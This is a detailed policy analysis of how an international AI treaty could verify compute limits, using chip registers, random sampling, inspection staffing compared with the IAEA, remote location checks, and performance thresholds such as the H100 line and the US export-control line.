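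An inspection can also miss a violation. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) applies random sampling to Starlink's 7,852 satellites, any of which might hide a nuclear warhead. Inspecting a tenth of them gives a 37% chance of catching a party that has hidden five warheads. The chance would be 41% if inspections never missed a warhead, and 37.6% if they missed one in ten, which is close to Huber's figure (author's calculations: 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> and 1 − 0.91<sup>5</sup>). For chips, an inspector who misses one swapped serial number in ten needs a sample about 11% larger to compensate.

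Inspectors can combine simple checks on many items with careful checks on a few. In *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann start with the same formula and then apply more accurate instruments to smaller and smaller samples. Chip inspectors could read thousands of serial numbers and open only a few dozen servers to look for tampering, though the smaller sample would reveal only more widespread tampering.

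### Honest mistakes

The IAEA's rule counts a single defective item as a detection, which keeps the sample small. Applied to chips, this rule would cause many false alarms. If one register entry in a thousand is wrong because a technician replaced a broken server and forgot to report it, a sample of 2,307 will contain at least one such error about 90% of the time (author's calculation: 1 − 0.999<sup>2,307</sup>).

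The treaty needs a procedure for handling anomalies as well as a sample size. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes the IAEA's procedure. The agency asks the state for an explanation. It can also request more information, ask for access beyond what it normally has, or repeat the measurements, sometimes while the plant stops a production line for a recount. Each of these steps takes staff time that the sampling formula doesn't count, so sloppy records would take up more of inspectors' time than a larger sample would.

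### Sampling for forbidden training

Finding a chip in its place says nothing about what it has been doing. Shavit's scheme samples chips to find out. Each chip would save a fingerprint of part of the model in its memory at random moments, and owners would keep records of their training runs that explain the fingerprints. If inspectors examine even one chip that took part in a forbidden run, they can trace the run from its log. The number of chips to examine in each monitoring period is

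s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e<sup>−fT<sub>m</sub></sup>))] × (T<sub>m</sub> ÷ T)

Here p is the desired chance of detection, H the limit in FLOP, a the FLOP one chip performs per day, T the length of the run in days, C the number of chips, f the number of fingerprints per day and T<sub>m</sub> the monitoring period in days. A run of size H needs at least H ÷ (aT) chips, so H ÷ (aTC) is the share of all chips that must have taken part. The term with f and T<sub>m</sub> is the chance that a chip that took part saved at least one fingerprint. Apart from that term, the formula is the nuclear rule in a slightly different form, with H ÷ (aT) in place of d and 1 − p in place of β.

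The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the limit, because a fingerprint taken before a run passes the limit could come from a legal run. To catch violators sooner, a treaty body can use half the limit in the formula.

Shavit works out the sample for ten million chips as fast as the H100, a 90% chance of detection, runs of 30 days and one fingerprint every ten days:

| Size of training run (FLOP) | Chips to examine per year |
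|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> (GPT-3, 2020) | 2,430,000 |
| 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> (PaLM, 2022) | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 58 |

Faster chips make violations harder to catch, since a violator needs fewer of them. With ten million chips three times as fast as the H100, catching a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes 232,000 examinations a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, so this would require 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

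The world's stock of chips has since passed the 30 million H100-equivalents in Shavit's scenario, and is estimated at 43 million for September 2026. The sample grows with the stock's total computing power, so the same detection standard would now take about 332,000 examinations and 332 inspectors. A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take about 3,300 inspectors (author's calculations: 77,200 × 4.3, and ten times as many for a limit one-tenth the size).

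Both figures assume that the chips already write trustworthy logs. Shavit noted in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone on sale without the security features needed for such logs, and far more have been sold since.

### Chips that nobody declared

Inspectors draw their sample from the register, so they can't select an undeclared chip however large the sample is. If an owner has 100,000 chips, declares 90,000 and follows the rules for those, inspectors could examine every declared chip and find nothing wrong.

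Sampling tests whether a declaration is true, but other evidence is needed to show whether it is complete. Shavit therefore combines inspections with monitoring of the chip supply chain, so that nobody can secretly stockpile chips and understate the total. Searching for undeclared sites is a further, separate task.

Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty. Their basic agreements cover declared material, and a supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives them more information and access to more places. The EU told the IAEA's board in June 2026 that these protocols are indispensable for assurance about undeclared material. Even with a protocol in force, reaching that assurance takes a long time. For 2024, the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had both kinds of agreement. For 61 others, it could conclude this only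 about declared material.

Sampling also requires that inspectors have access to the sites. In 2025, according to the EU statement, the agency could draw no conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities, because Iran did not cooperate. A state could defeat any sampling plan by shutting inspectors out of its data centers, but the refusal would be hard to hide.

### How many sites there are

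Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, made the most detailed public estimate of how many data centers exist. They added up the large sites that technology companies report and compared the result with the industry's total electricity use. Their ranges are 70% confidence intervals:

| Power capacity | Data centers worldwide, 2023 | H100s that would fit at the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100 megawatts | 110–225 | 78,000 |
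| Above 10 megawatts | 335–1,325 | 7,800 |
| Above 0.1 megawatts | 10,000–30,000 | 78 |

*The last column is the author's calculation, using Pilz and Heim's figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s.*

The count of small sites is rough. Other estimates cited by Pilz and Heim range from 5,000 to 21,000 data centers, and Pilz and Heim expect these to omit small company-owned sites and Chinese sites. All the estimates cover data centers of every kind, most of which run websites, banking systems or email and contain no large AI cluster. A treaty body would need to visit only the sites with covered chips, but it would first have to identify them.

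The 2023 figures are probably too low now. Pilz and Heim expected the market to grow by about 10% a year and thought that capacity could hardly grow faster than 40%. If the number of sites above 10 megawatts grew at the lower rate, there would be 455 to 1,800 by September 2026. At the higher rate, there would be 980 to 3,900 (author's calculation, 3.2 years of growth). The real number is probably nearer the lower range, because much of the new capacity is in bigger buildings rather than more of them.

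Chip sales can be used to check the estimated number of sites. If all of the roughly 33 million accelerators sold by September 2026 drew as much power as H100s and stood in new data centers of typical size, 20 megawatts, they would fill about 2,100 sites. At 100 megawatts per site, they would fill about 420 (author's calculations). A reasonable guess is that most of the world's AI computing power sits in a few hundred to a couple of thousand sites. Nobody has published a complete list of them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's catalogue of large AI data centers covers only 15% of the 20.2 million accelerators in Epoch's count, or about three million chips.

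Inspectors could not safely check only the large sites. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that several medium-sized groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a model together over a network. Five thousand H100s need about 6.4 megawatts, so a site of that size would fall outside the 10-megawatt class. The 130 H100s that could break the MIRI draft's limit in 90 days need only 0.17 megawatts (author's calculations). Lowering the limit on training would bring the number of sites to watch closer to the 10,000 to 30,000 in the bottom row.

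Pilz and Heim estimate that 30–50% of all hardware is in shared data centers, where one company runs the building and others install their own servers. Inspectors can check several owners' declarations in one visit to a shared building, but they may need permission from each owner.

### How a sample turns into visits

The number of trips a random sample requires depends on how many sites hold the chips. If the 2,307 sampled chips came from 500 sites of equal size, inspectors would visit nearly every site and check four or five chips at each, on average. If the chips were spread over 20,000 equal sites, inspectors would visit about 2,180 of them, mostly to check a single chip (author's calculations). Real sites differ greatly in size, so inspectors would make fewer trips in both cases.

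Inspectors could instead visit a random selection of sites and check those thoroughly. This works badly if all the cheating happens at one site. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), an audit that selects each item with 10% probability catches at least one of fifty bad items more than 99% of the time, but catches a single bad item only 10% of the time. Because one site can hold enough chips for a forbidden training run, a treaty body would probably want to inspect every large site each year and sample only the small ones.

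### What existing inspectorates manage

The IAEA is the closest model for an AI inspectorate, and its safeguards apply in 192 states. In 2025, it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In 2024, its inspectors covered more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

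NEI Magazine reports that inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, on more than 3,000 verifications. That is about 4.7 days per verification, or 50 days per inspector per year if we use the 2021 count of 280 inspectors (author's calculations).

If a data center took as long as a nuclear site, one visit a year to each would look like this:

| | 335 sites | 1,325 sites | 10,000 sites | 30,000 sites |
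|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register filings (hours) | 660 | 2,600 | 19,800 | 59,400 |
| Transfer records (hours) | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Visits (hours) | 12,500 | 49,500 | 373,000 | 1,120,000 |
| Visits (days) | 1,560 | 6,180 | 46,700 | 140,000 |
| Inspectors | 31 | 124 | 930 | 2,800 |

*Author's calculations: four filings of 29.7 minutes per site, 12.5 million new chips moving in consignments of 1,000, visits of 4.7 days at 8 hours a day, and 50 days in the field per inspector. Small sites would receive smaller consignments, which would raise the transfer figure in the last two columns.*

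Visits account for 80–95% of the hours in every column. An agreement limited to sites above 10 megawatts would need fewer than half the field days that the IAEA spent in 2023. An agreement covering every data center above 0.1 megawatts would need three to ten times the IAEA's total. Checking a few serial numbers may be quicker than measuring uranium, but even one-day visits to 30,000 sites would take twice the IAEA's field time.

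The permanent access that the MIRI draft provides would require far more inspectors. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five people, so 335 sites would need about 1,700 inspectors and 1,325 sites about 6,800 (author's calculation: 8,760 hours in a year ÷ 1,700 working hours per person). The IAEA avoids this staffing need with cameras, seals and machines that count and measure nuclear material automatically. In a data center, a camera that records every server leaving a hall would serve a similar purpose.

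Governments have also accepted agreements with very little inspection. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Eighteen inspections would reach about 5% of the data centers above 10 megawatts if there are 335 of them, and just over 1% if there are 1,325 (author's calculation). That quota can deter cheating between two rivals with a few dozen known bases each, but it would do little to deter cheating across this many data centers.

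Funding may limit inspections more than precedent does. Massimo Aparo, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, believes the agency is under greater financial strain than ever before (Madden 2026, in *Viewpoint*). A new inspectorate several times the IAEA's size would have to compete for funds from many of the same governments.

### Checking a chip's location remotely

Some visits only confirm that chips are at their registered locations, which the chips could do remotely. In the method that Scher and Thiergart describe, a chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the response times show roughly where it is. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometers away (author's calculation). An owner can delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it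 seem closer.

The method reveals only a chip's general location and requires no access to the building, so states may find it easier to accept. Inspectors would also not need to sample chips to check their locations, since a computer could contact every declared chip each day. These checks would detect a resale when a chip responded from the wrong country, which would help most with chips that change hands often.

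Its weak point is the secret key a chip uses to sign its answers. Anyone who extracts the key can put another machine at the declared address to answer in the chip's place. Shavit says security experts widely accept that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, but adds that most such attacks leave visible damage. Inspectors would therefore still have to examine a random sample of chips by hand. If 10,000 chips in a register of 7.7 million had been tampered with, the formula would again give 2,307 checks.

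Remote checks save the most inspection work when owners send the sampled chips to the inspectors. Shavit suggests taking them to a neutral site. This is practical because AI chips usually sit in servers that technicians can easily remove, and owners can take out the storage drives before shipping. Some owners might prefer this to letting foreign inspectors into their buildings. Thousands of small sites would then each send a single chip to one of a few laboratories, and inspectors would travel mainly to large sites.

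Chips already in use are harder to check than new ones. Scher and Thiergart expect location checks to require either newly made chips or a second processor added to existing ones, with better protection against tampering than chips had in 2024. If every new chip could report its location, such chips would soon make up most of the world's computing power, because sales are growing fast. Inspectors would still have to count every older chip on site or have a second processor added to it.

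## A line at the performance of the H100

A threshold at the H100's TPP of 15,824 would have covered about 7.7 million accelerators in late 2025. They made up 39% of the accelerators sold since 2022 and 69% of the combined computing power of all those sold. The number of accelerators covered has probably doubled since then. The threshold is well above the TPP of the cards in homes and offices. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, a high-end workstation card, performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second according to Epoch AI, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, about half the threshold (author's calculation).

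### The count in late 2025

| Maker | Chips at or above the line | Units (millions) | Range (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | H100, H200, H800 | 4.42 | 3.7–5.2 | 4.42 |
| Nvidia | B100, B200, B300 | 2.54 | 2.2–3.0 | 6.41 |
| AMD | MI300X, MI325X, MI350X, MI355X | 0.63 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.89 |
| Google | TPU v7 | 0.08 | 0.04–0.12 | 0.19 |
| **Total** | | **7.68** | **6.6–8.9** | **11.92** |

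*Author's sums of Epoch AI's estimates to September or October 2025. The range for the total assumes that errors for different makers are independent. Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.*

Using Huang's sales figures for Hopper and Blackwell chips would raise the total only slightly, to 7.8 million. The table omits Intel's Gaudi 3, which is also above the line. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of them in 2025, but Epoch AI doubts that it did. Meeting that target would have added about 3% to the total.

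More than half of the covered chips are almost exactly at the line. The H100's TPP is 15,824 at 16 bits and 15,832 at 8 bits (author's calculation: 1,979 × 8). If a treaty covered only chips "above 15,824", the status of 4.4 million chips would depend on how Nvidia rounds the figures in its brochures. Drafters could avoid this by setting the line at 15,000. The count also assumes that every H100 runs at full speed, and any slower versions would be exempt.

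### Growth in 2026

Almost every new American accelerator is above the line. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025 and will sell 5.9 million in 2026, mostly B300s and Rubins. Fubon forecasts 8.2 million for 2026. Google has moved most of its production to the TPU v7 and later models. Amazon's Trainium3, with a TPP of about 20,100, is the first Amazon chip that the line would cover.

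| Maker | Covered by late 2025 (millions) | Added by September 2026 (millions) | Basis for the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 6.96 | 5.3–7.1 | 0.9 million in late 2025, plus three-quarters of 5.9 or 8.2 million |
| Google | 0.08 | 1.8 | Broadcom's shipments from February to July, continued at the same pace |
| AMD | 0.63 | 0.5 | Four quarters at the pace of the third quarter of 2025 |
| Amazon | 0 | 0.2 | Morgan Stanley's forecast of Trainium3 production in 2025 |
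| **Total** | **7.7** | **7.8–9.5** | |

*Author's projection.*

The register would therefore hold between 15 and 17 million chips by the end of September 2026. The Nvidia figure is probably a little high, because sales tend to rise during the year. The Google and Amazon figures are probably low, since they leave out TPUs shipped from November to January and any Trainium3s made in 2026.

The share of computing power above the line has also grown. The exempt chips of late 2025 add up to 5.4 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei has probably added about 0.7 million in 2026. Out of an estimated world total of 43 million, that leaves about 85% above the line (author's calculation). Late sales of older TPUs and Trainium2s would lower this share slightly. A fixed line covers more of the world's computing power each year without any amendment, but the register grows too.

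### The inspection work

The main argument for this line is that a small inspectorate could do the inspections. The chips it would cover, as of late 2025, have a total rated power of about 6.9 gigawatts. A data center typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI, so these chips would fill about 140 sites of 100 megawatts or 690 sites of 20 megawatts. If each visit took 4.7 days, as in nuclear inspections, visiting every site once a year would require 13 to 65 inspectors.

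By September 2026 there would be 360 to 1,800 such sites, which would need 34 to 170 inspectors. These figures are based on the lower estimate of growth and a power draw of 1,400 watts for each added chip, the same as a B300 (author's calculations). Even 170 inspectors is fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The register would roughly double, and so would the random sample of chips to check.

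Some sites are far larger than these averages. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the example of Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 chips built by Elon Musk's company xAI. Thirty-eight clusters of that size could have held every covered chip in late 2025 (author's calculation).

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) probably hold only 54–63% of the chips the H100 line covers, even if they bought every covered chip AMD sold (author's calculation). They own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), but that share includes the TPUs and Trainiums that Google and Amazon keep for themselves, and the H100 line exempts nearly all of those sold by late 2025. Most of the covered chips are Nvidia's, and 40–50% of Nvidia's data-center revenue comes from customers other than these five.

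The other customers range from large cloud companies to owners of a single server. There is no public count of these small owners. If 1% of the covered chips of late 2025 were in eight-chip servers at separate addresses, inspectors would have about 9,600 more sites to visit (author's calculation: 7.68 million × 1% ÷ 8). The estimate of 13 to 65 inspectors would be far too low without a rule for small owners, such as exempting very small holdings or letting their owners send chips to a laboratory.

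Recording transfers would take little time while the chips are new. Recording 7.8 million additions in consignments of 1,000 would take about 1,600 hours. Resales could take more time as the first H100s age. Nvidia sold about 930,000 H100s by the end of 2023, and if they last three to six years, most will reach the end of their lives between 2026 and 2029. Recording one resale of each would take 46,000 hours if owners sold them singly, or 5,800 if they sold them in servers of eight (author's calculations).

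### Large fleets just below the line

In late 2025, 4.4 million accelerators had between two-thirds and 99% of the H100's performance. Together they held 21% of the world's AI computing power. Lowering the line would bring them in one model at a time:

| Line (TPP) | Chip added | TPP of that chip | Chips covered (millions) | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,824 | None | | 7.7 | 69% |
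| 15,000 | AMD MI300A | 15,700 | 7.8 | 69% |
| 14,000 | Google TPU v6e | 14,700 | 10.1 | 81% |
| 12,000 | Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,500–12,800 | 10.7 | 84% |
| 10,000 | Amazon Trainium2 | 10,700 | 12.1 | 90% |

*Author's calculations from Epoch AI's chip counts and speeds, for late 2025, with Trainium2 at the corrected 1.4 million.*

The MI300A falls below the line by less than 1%, but AMD sold only about 114,000 of them, many for the American government supercomputer El Capitan. The TPU v6e, which falls 7% below the line, matters much more because Google had about 2.3 million of them. Of the 5.7 million TPUs that Google had bought since late 2022, the line would have covered only 80,000. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but inspectors would have seen mainly the part it bought from Nvidia.

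A line at the H100's performance can also miss an entire site. Epoch AI lists Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in the world in June 2025, with the computing power of 300,000 H100s. The data center, which the AI company Anthropic uses, runs on Trainium2 chips, which fall below the line. By December it had about 714,000 of them, with a 90% interval of 500,000 to 1 million, and inspectors enforcing the line would not have had to check any of them.

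Newer chips from Google and Amazon are above the line, so their fleets below it will shrink in relative terms if both companies keep buying the fastest chips they can. A treaty would give them a reason to buy slower chips instead. Google pays about $4,400 per H100-equivalent for the v6e, which is below the line, and $5,000 for the v7, which is above it. Both draw about 410 watts per H100-equivalent (author's calculations from Epoch AI's prices and power ratings), so staying below the line would not raise Google's spending on chips or the power they draw. However, Google would need 2.5 times as many chips if it used the v6e instead of the v7 for the same computing power. It would also need more servers and cables, and the extra communication would slow large training runs.

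Nvidia has already designed chips to stay within US export limits, including the A800, H800 and H20. Those limits forced it to sell a weaker chip or give up a market. But if a treaty drew its line at the H100's performance, a chipmaker could avoid inspection by making a chip a few percent slower.

### Unequal inspection in China and elsewhere

The line would have excluded every Huawei accelerator in the 2025 data, about 1.25 million chips. The Ascend 910C has roughly four-fifths of the H100's TPP, and the older 910B has about a third. The line would also have excluded the Siyuan 590, which has a TPP of about 4,500. Cambricon sold about 135,000 of these chips in 2024 and 2025.

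Of the 3.0 million Ascends and Nvidia chips designed for China, only the 116,000 H800s reach the line:

| | Share of chips covered | Share of computing power covered |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips and Nvidia's models for China | 4% | 11% |
| All other accelerators | 46% | 73% |

*Author's calculations from Epoch AI's estimates for late 2025.*

The United States would open most of its AI computing power to inspection, while China would open about a tenth of its own. American negotiators would probably not accept this unless China gave something in return.

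The table does not count covered chips that were smuggled into China. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that over 100,000 A100s and H100s were smuggled in during 2024, though the number is very uncertain. A complete Chinese declaration would have to list the smuggled H100s, so their owners would be admitting that they obtained them in breach of US rules. The treaty might need to offer these owners an amnesty to get an honest register.

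Legal imports could narrow the gap. In April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export the H200, a covered chip, to China. But Chinese companies could avoid inspection by buying Ascends instead, so the treaty would favor Huawei in its home market.

Huawei's 2026 chips do not cross the line either. Epoch AI expects the company to make 1.5 million accelerators this year: 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, 430,000 more 910Cs and 320,000 Ascend 950DTs. Huawei's roadmap lists both versions of the 950 at 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 2,000 trillion at 4 bits, for a TPP of 8,000. The 950DTs on sale in one of its servers are slower. Huawei lists 3,400 trillion 16-bit operations per second for eight of them, which is a TPP of 6,800 each, or 43% of the line (author's calculations).

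The 950 is further below the line than the 910C it replaces. Epoch AI's explanation is that Huawei now depends more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, and uses smaller pieces of silicon because SMIC's process produces more defects. Even a line at 10,000, which would cover the 910C, would miss the 950.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD reaches 10<sup>18</sup> 8-bit operations per second with 1,024 chips, equal to about 505 H100s (author's calculation), and Huawei plans a version with 8,192 chips for late 2026. A line at the H100's performance would not cover the chips in either system.

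How much this gap matters depends on the treaty's purpose. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's. A gap of that size could be acceptable in an agreement meant to keep either country from racing far ahead, but not in a ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, since 130 H100s are enough to complete such a run in 90 days.

Huawei's next chip could be the first to reach the line. Huawei now plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, according to *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (dpa-AFX, 2026). *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) reports that this is nine months earlier than planned. Under Huawei's roadmap, performance doubles with each of the next two generations, so the 960 should have a TPP of about 16,000, which is 1% above the line. Doubling the TPP of the slower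 950DT in Huawei's server would give only 13,600, which is below the line (author's calculations). Even if the 960 matches the roadmap, Huawei could keep it off the register by lowering its speed by a little over 1%.

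## The US export-control line and the data-center chips beneath it

A lower threshold, at the export-control line of 4,800 TPP, would have covered about 14.4 million accelerators in late 2025, nearly twice as many as the H100 line. These chips had 95% of the computing power of all accelerators sold since 2022, compared with 69% for those covered by the H100 line. The lower threshold would also cover all the Ascend chips that Huawei is making in 2026.

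### What the US rule covers

The number comes from classification 3A090 in the US export control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave the classification its present form, with a stricter paragraph (.a) and a milder one (.b). Each paragraph has two tests, and a chip that meets either one falls under it:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
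|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its processor silicon in square millimeters. Only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors counts toward the area. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824 and 814 square millimeters of this silicon, so its performance density is 15,824 ÷ 814 = 19.4.

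The density tests stop designers from escaping the rule by making smaller chips. Suppose Nvidia cut the H100's design into four equal parts. Each part would have a TPP of 3,956, well below 4,800, but its density would be 19.4, so paragraph .a would cover it. Each part would need 668 square millimeters of silicon, instead of about 204, to get below a density of 5.92, and paragraph .b would still cover it (author's calculations).

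Nvidia's H20, made for China, shows how a chip can stay outside these controls. Its processor is the same size as the H100's, 814 square millimeters, but its TPP is only 2,368, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9. That density is too low for the second test in each paragraph, and the TPP is 1.3% too low for the first test in paragraph .b. With a TPP of 2,400 or more, the chip would have needed at least 1,500 square millimeters of silicon to stay outside the controls, nearly twice the area of an H100 (author's calculations).

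The rule also exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800, whatever their density, if their makers neither design nor market them for data centers. Without this exemption, the density tests would cover many ordinary graphics cards. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, also describes a lighter procedure in which exporters of some chips just below the restricted level notify the government.

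A treaty could copy the technical tests more safely than the marketing test, because an inspector can measure a chip more easily than check its maker's intentions. A maker could sell a chip with a TPP of 4,700 as a workstation product, and a buyer could then install thousands of them in a data center.

US license records would not provide a treaty register either, because the controls depend on the buyer as well as the chip. Guidance issued in May by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) covers sales to companies whose ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries, even when the buyer itself is elsewhere. Nvidia needs no export license to sell to an American data center, so the records would miss most of the world's AI computing power.

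### The count at 4,800

Most of the computing power gained by lowering the line comes from chips with a TPP above 10,000:

| Threshold (TPP) | Main chips added | Chips added (millions) | H100-equivalents added (millions) | H100-equivalents per added chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,824 | H100, H200, B200, B300 | 7.7 | 11.9 | 1.55 |
| 10,000 | TPU v6e, Trainium2, Ascend 910C | 4.4 | 3.7 | 0.83 |
| 4,800 | A100, TPU v5p, Ascend 910B | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
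| None | TPU v5e, H20, Trainium1 | 5.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

*Author's sums of Epoch AI's estimates for late 2025, with Trainium2 at the corrected 1.4 million.*

The first three rows add up to 14.4 million chips, or 74% of all accelerators sold since 2022. The total would be 15.5 million using the uncorrected January table, which has a higher figure for Trainium2. If the errors for different makers are independent, the true number is probably between 13 and 16 million (author's calculation from Epoch AI's intervals, with 10% either way for Trainium2).

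About 1.6 million of the covered chips are barely above the line. The A100 and its Chinese version, the A800, have a TPP of 4,992, 4% above the line. The Ascend 910B usually has a TPP of 5,120, but Epoch AI reports that its versions range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The slowest would have a TPP of 4,480 (author's calculation: 280 × 16) and be exempt. Nobody has published how many of the 600,000 910Bs belong to each version.

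Cambricon's Siyuan 590 could fall on either side of the line. A bank's report gives it a TPP of 4,493, but a slide attributed to the company's co-founder lists 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which equals a TPP of 5,520 (author's calculation). The count above excludes the roughly 135,000 Siyuan 590s. It also excludes A100s sold before 2022, because Epoch AI's data start a year and a half after Nvidia first shipped the chip in June 2020. Many of those older A100s are near the end of their working lives.

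By September 2026 the register would have grown to between 23 and 25 million chips, including 7.8 to 9.5 million new chips above the H100 line and about 1.1 million new Ascends (author's projection, using three-quarters of Huawei's expected output for the year). Under the wider projection of 29 to 37 million accelerators of all kinds, the register would hold 24 to 32 million. In late 2025 the lower line would have made the register nearly twice as large as the H100 line would, but by September 2026 only about one and a half times as large, because most new chips are above both lines. If makers sold no new chips below 4,800, the exempt accelerators would have had about 2% of the world's AI computing power.

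The lower line also treats China and other countries more equally:

| | Computing power covered at the H100 line | Computing power covered at 4,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips and Nvidia's models for China | 11% | 79% |
| All other accelerators | 73% | 96% |

*Author's calculations from Epoch AI's estimates for late 2025.*

Most of the chips still exempt in the first row are H20s. Huawei would also find it harder to get below this line, because the Ascend 950's TPP of 8,000 would have to fall by 40%.

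### Inspecting twice as many chips

Doubling the register does not have to double the number of random checks. Inspectors could choose chips in proportion to their speed, so that a B300 would be about eight times as likely to be checked as an A100. The number of checks then depends on computing power and not on the number of chips:

checks ≈ 3 × (computing power on the register ÷ missing computing power to be detected)

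As before, the accepted chance of missing the violation is 5%. A cheater gains nothing by hiding one chip model instead of another, because hiding the same computing power takes more A100s than B300s, and the extra chips make up for the lower chance that inspectors check any given A100.

To detect missing chips with the combined computing power of 10,000 H100s, inspectors would need about 3,600 checks at the H100 line, 4,900 at the export-control line and 5,200 for every accelerator in the table (author's calculations for late 2025). The 3,600 checks exceed the 2,307 needed to detect 10,000 missing chips because many covered chips are faster than an H100, so a cheater could hide fewer of them to get the same computing power.

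The number of sites also grows less than the register. The added chips have a combined power rating of about 3.1 gigawatts, against 6.9 gigawatts for those at or above the H100 line. With the usual doubling for cooling and other equipment, all the covered chips would fill 200 sites of 100 megawatts or 1,000 sites of 20 megawatts. Visiting each site once a year, at 4.7 days per visit, would take 19 to 94 inspectors (author's calculations). The covered sites would include Amazon's New Carlisle data center, which the H100 line would have missed entirely.

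These estimates assume that the added chips are in large buildings, which is reasonable for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainiums but less certain for A100s, the oldest large group on the register. If owners resold each of the million A100s and A800s once, recording the sales would take about 51,000 hours for chips sold singly, or 6,400 hours for chips sold in servers of eight (author's calculations, at 3 minutes per record).

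### The 5.1 million accelerators below the line

Four groups make up the known accelerators below 4,800:

| Chip | TPP | Units (millions) | Range (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v5e | About 3,150 | 2.36 | 1.6–3.3 | 0.47 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 1.50 | 1.2–1.9 | 0.22 |
| Amazon Trainium1 and Inferentia | About 3,040 for Trainium1 | 1.00 | 0.2–1.0 | 0.19 |
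| Google TPU v4 and v4i | About 4,400 and 2,200 | 0.29 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.04 |
| **Total** | | **5.15** | | **0.92** |

*Author's sums of Epoch AI's estimates. The ranges for Google and Nvidia add up the low and high ends for each quarter.*

The real total is higher because Epoch AI does not track every maker. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, and Epoch AI thinks most of them are older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. If Meta has 300,000 chips below the line, they and the uncounted L40 cards would raise the total by about 10% (author's calculation).

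Covering every accelerator would therefore add at least 5.1 million chips to the register, with combined computing power equal to about 0.9 million H100s. On average, 5.6 of these chips match one H100, while a chip above the line is slightly more powerful than an H100.

The extra work would still be modest because few owners are involved. Google and Amazon have 71% of the known chips below the line, and they would already be filing declarations for their newer ones. The H20s, TPUs and other chips with a published power rating would fill about 24 sites of 100 megawatts or 120 of 20 megawatts, even if they were all in separate buildings (author's calculations). The H20s would take more effort, since 1.5 million went to the Chinese market and no public list shows who has them.

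Drafters could also keep the 4,800 line and add the US density tests. The v5e would fall under paragraph .a if its processor had less than about 532 square millimeters of silicon (author's calculation: 3,150 ÷ 5.92). Epoch AI describes it as a small, cost-optimized chip, so it is probably below that size. Adding the v5e alone would bring the register to 16.8 million chips and coverage to 97% of computing power, but the H20 would still be exempt.

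### Chips designed to fit a rule

Nvidia has twice redesigned its chips to fit US limits. The first version of the rule, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it was fast at arithmetic and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Nvidia reduced the A100's connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result as the A800, and did the same with the H100 to make the H800. Neither chip lost any 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic speed, so both count the same as the originals under a threshold based on TPP.

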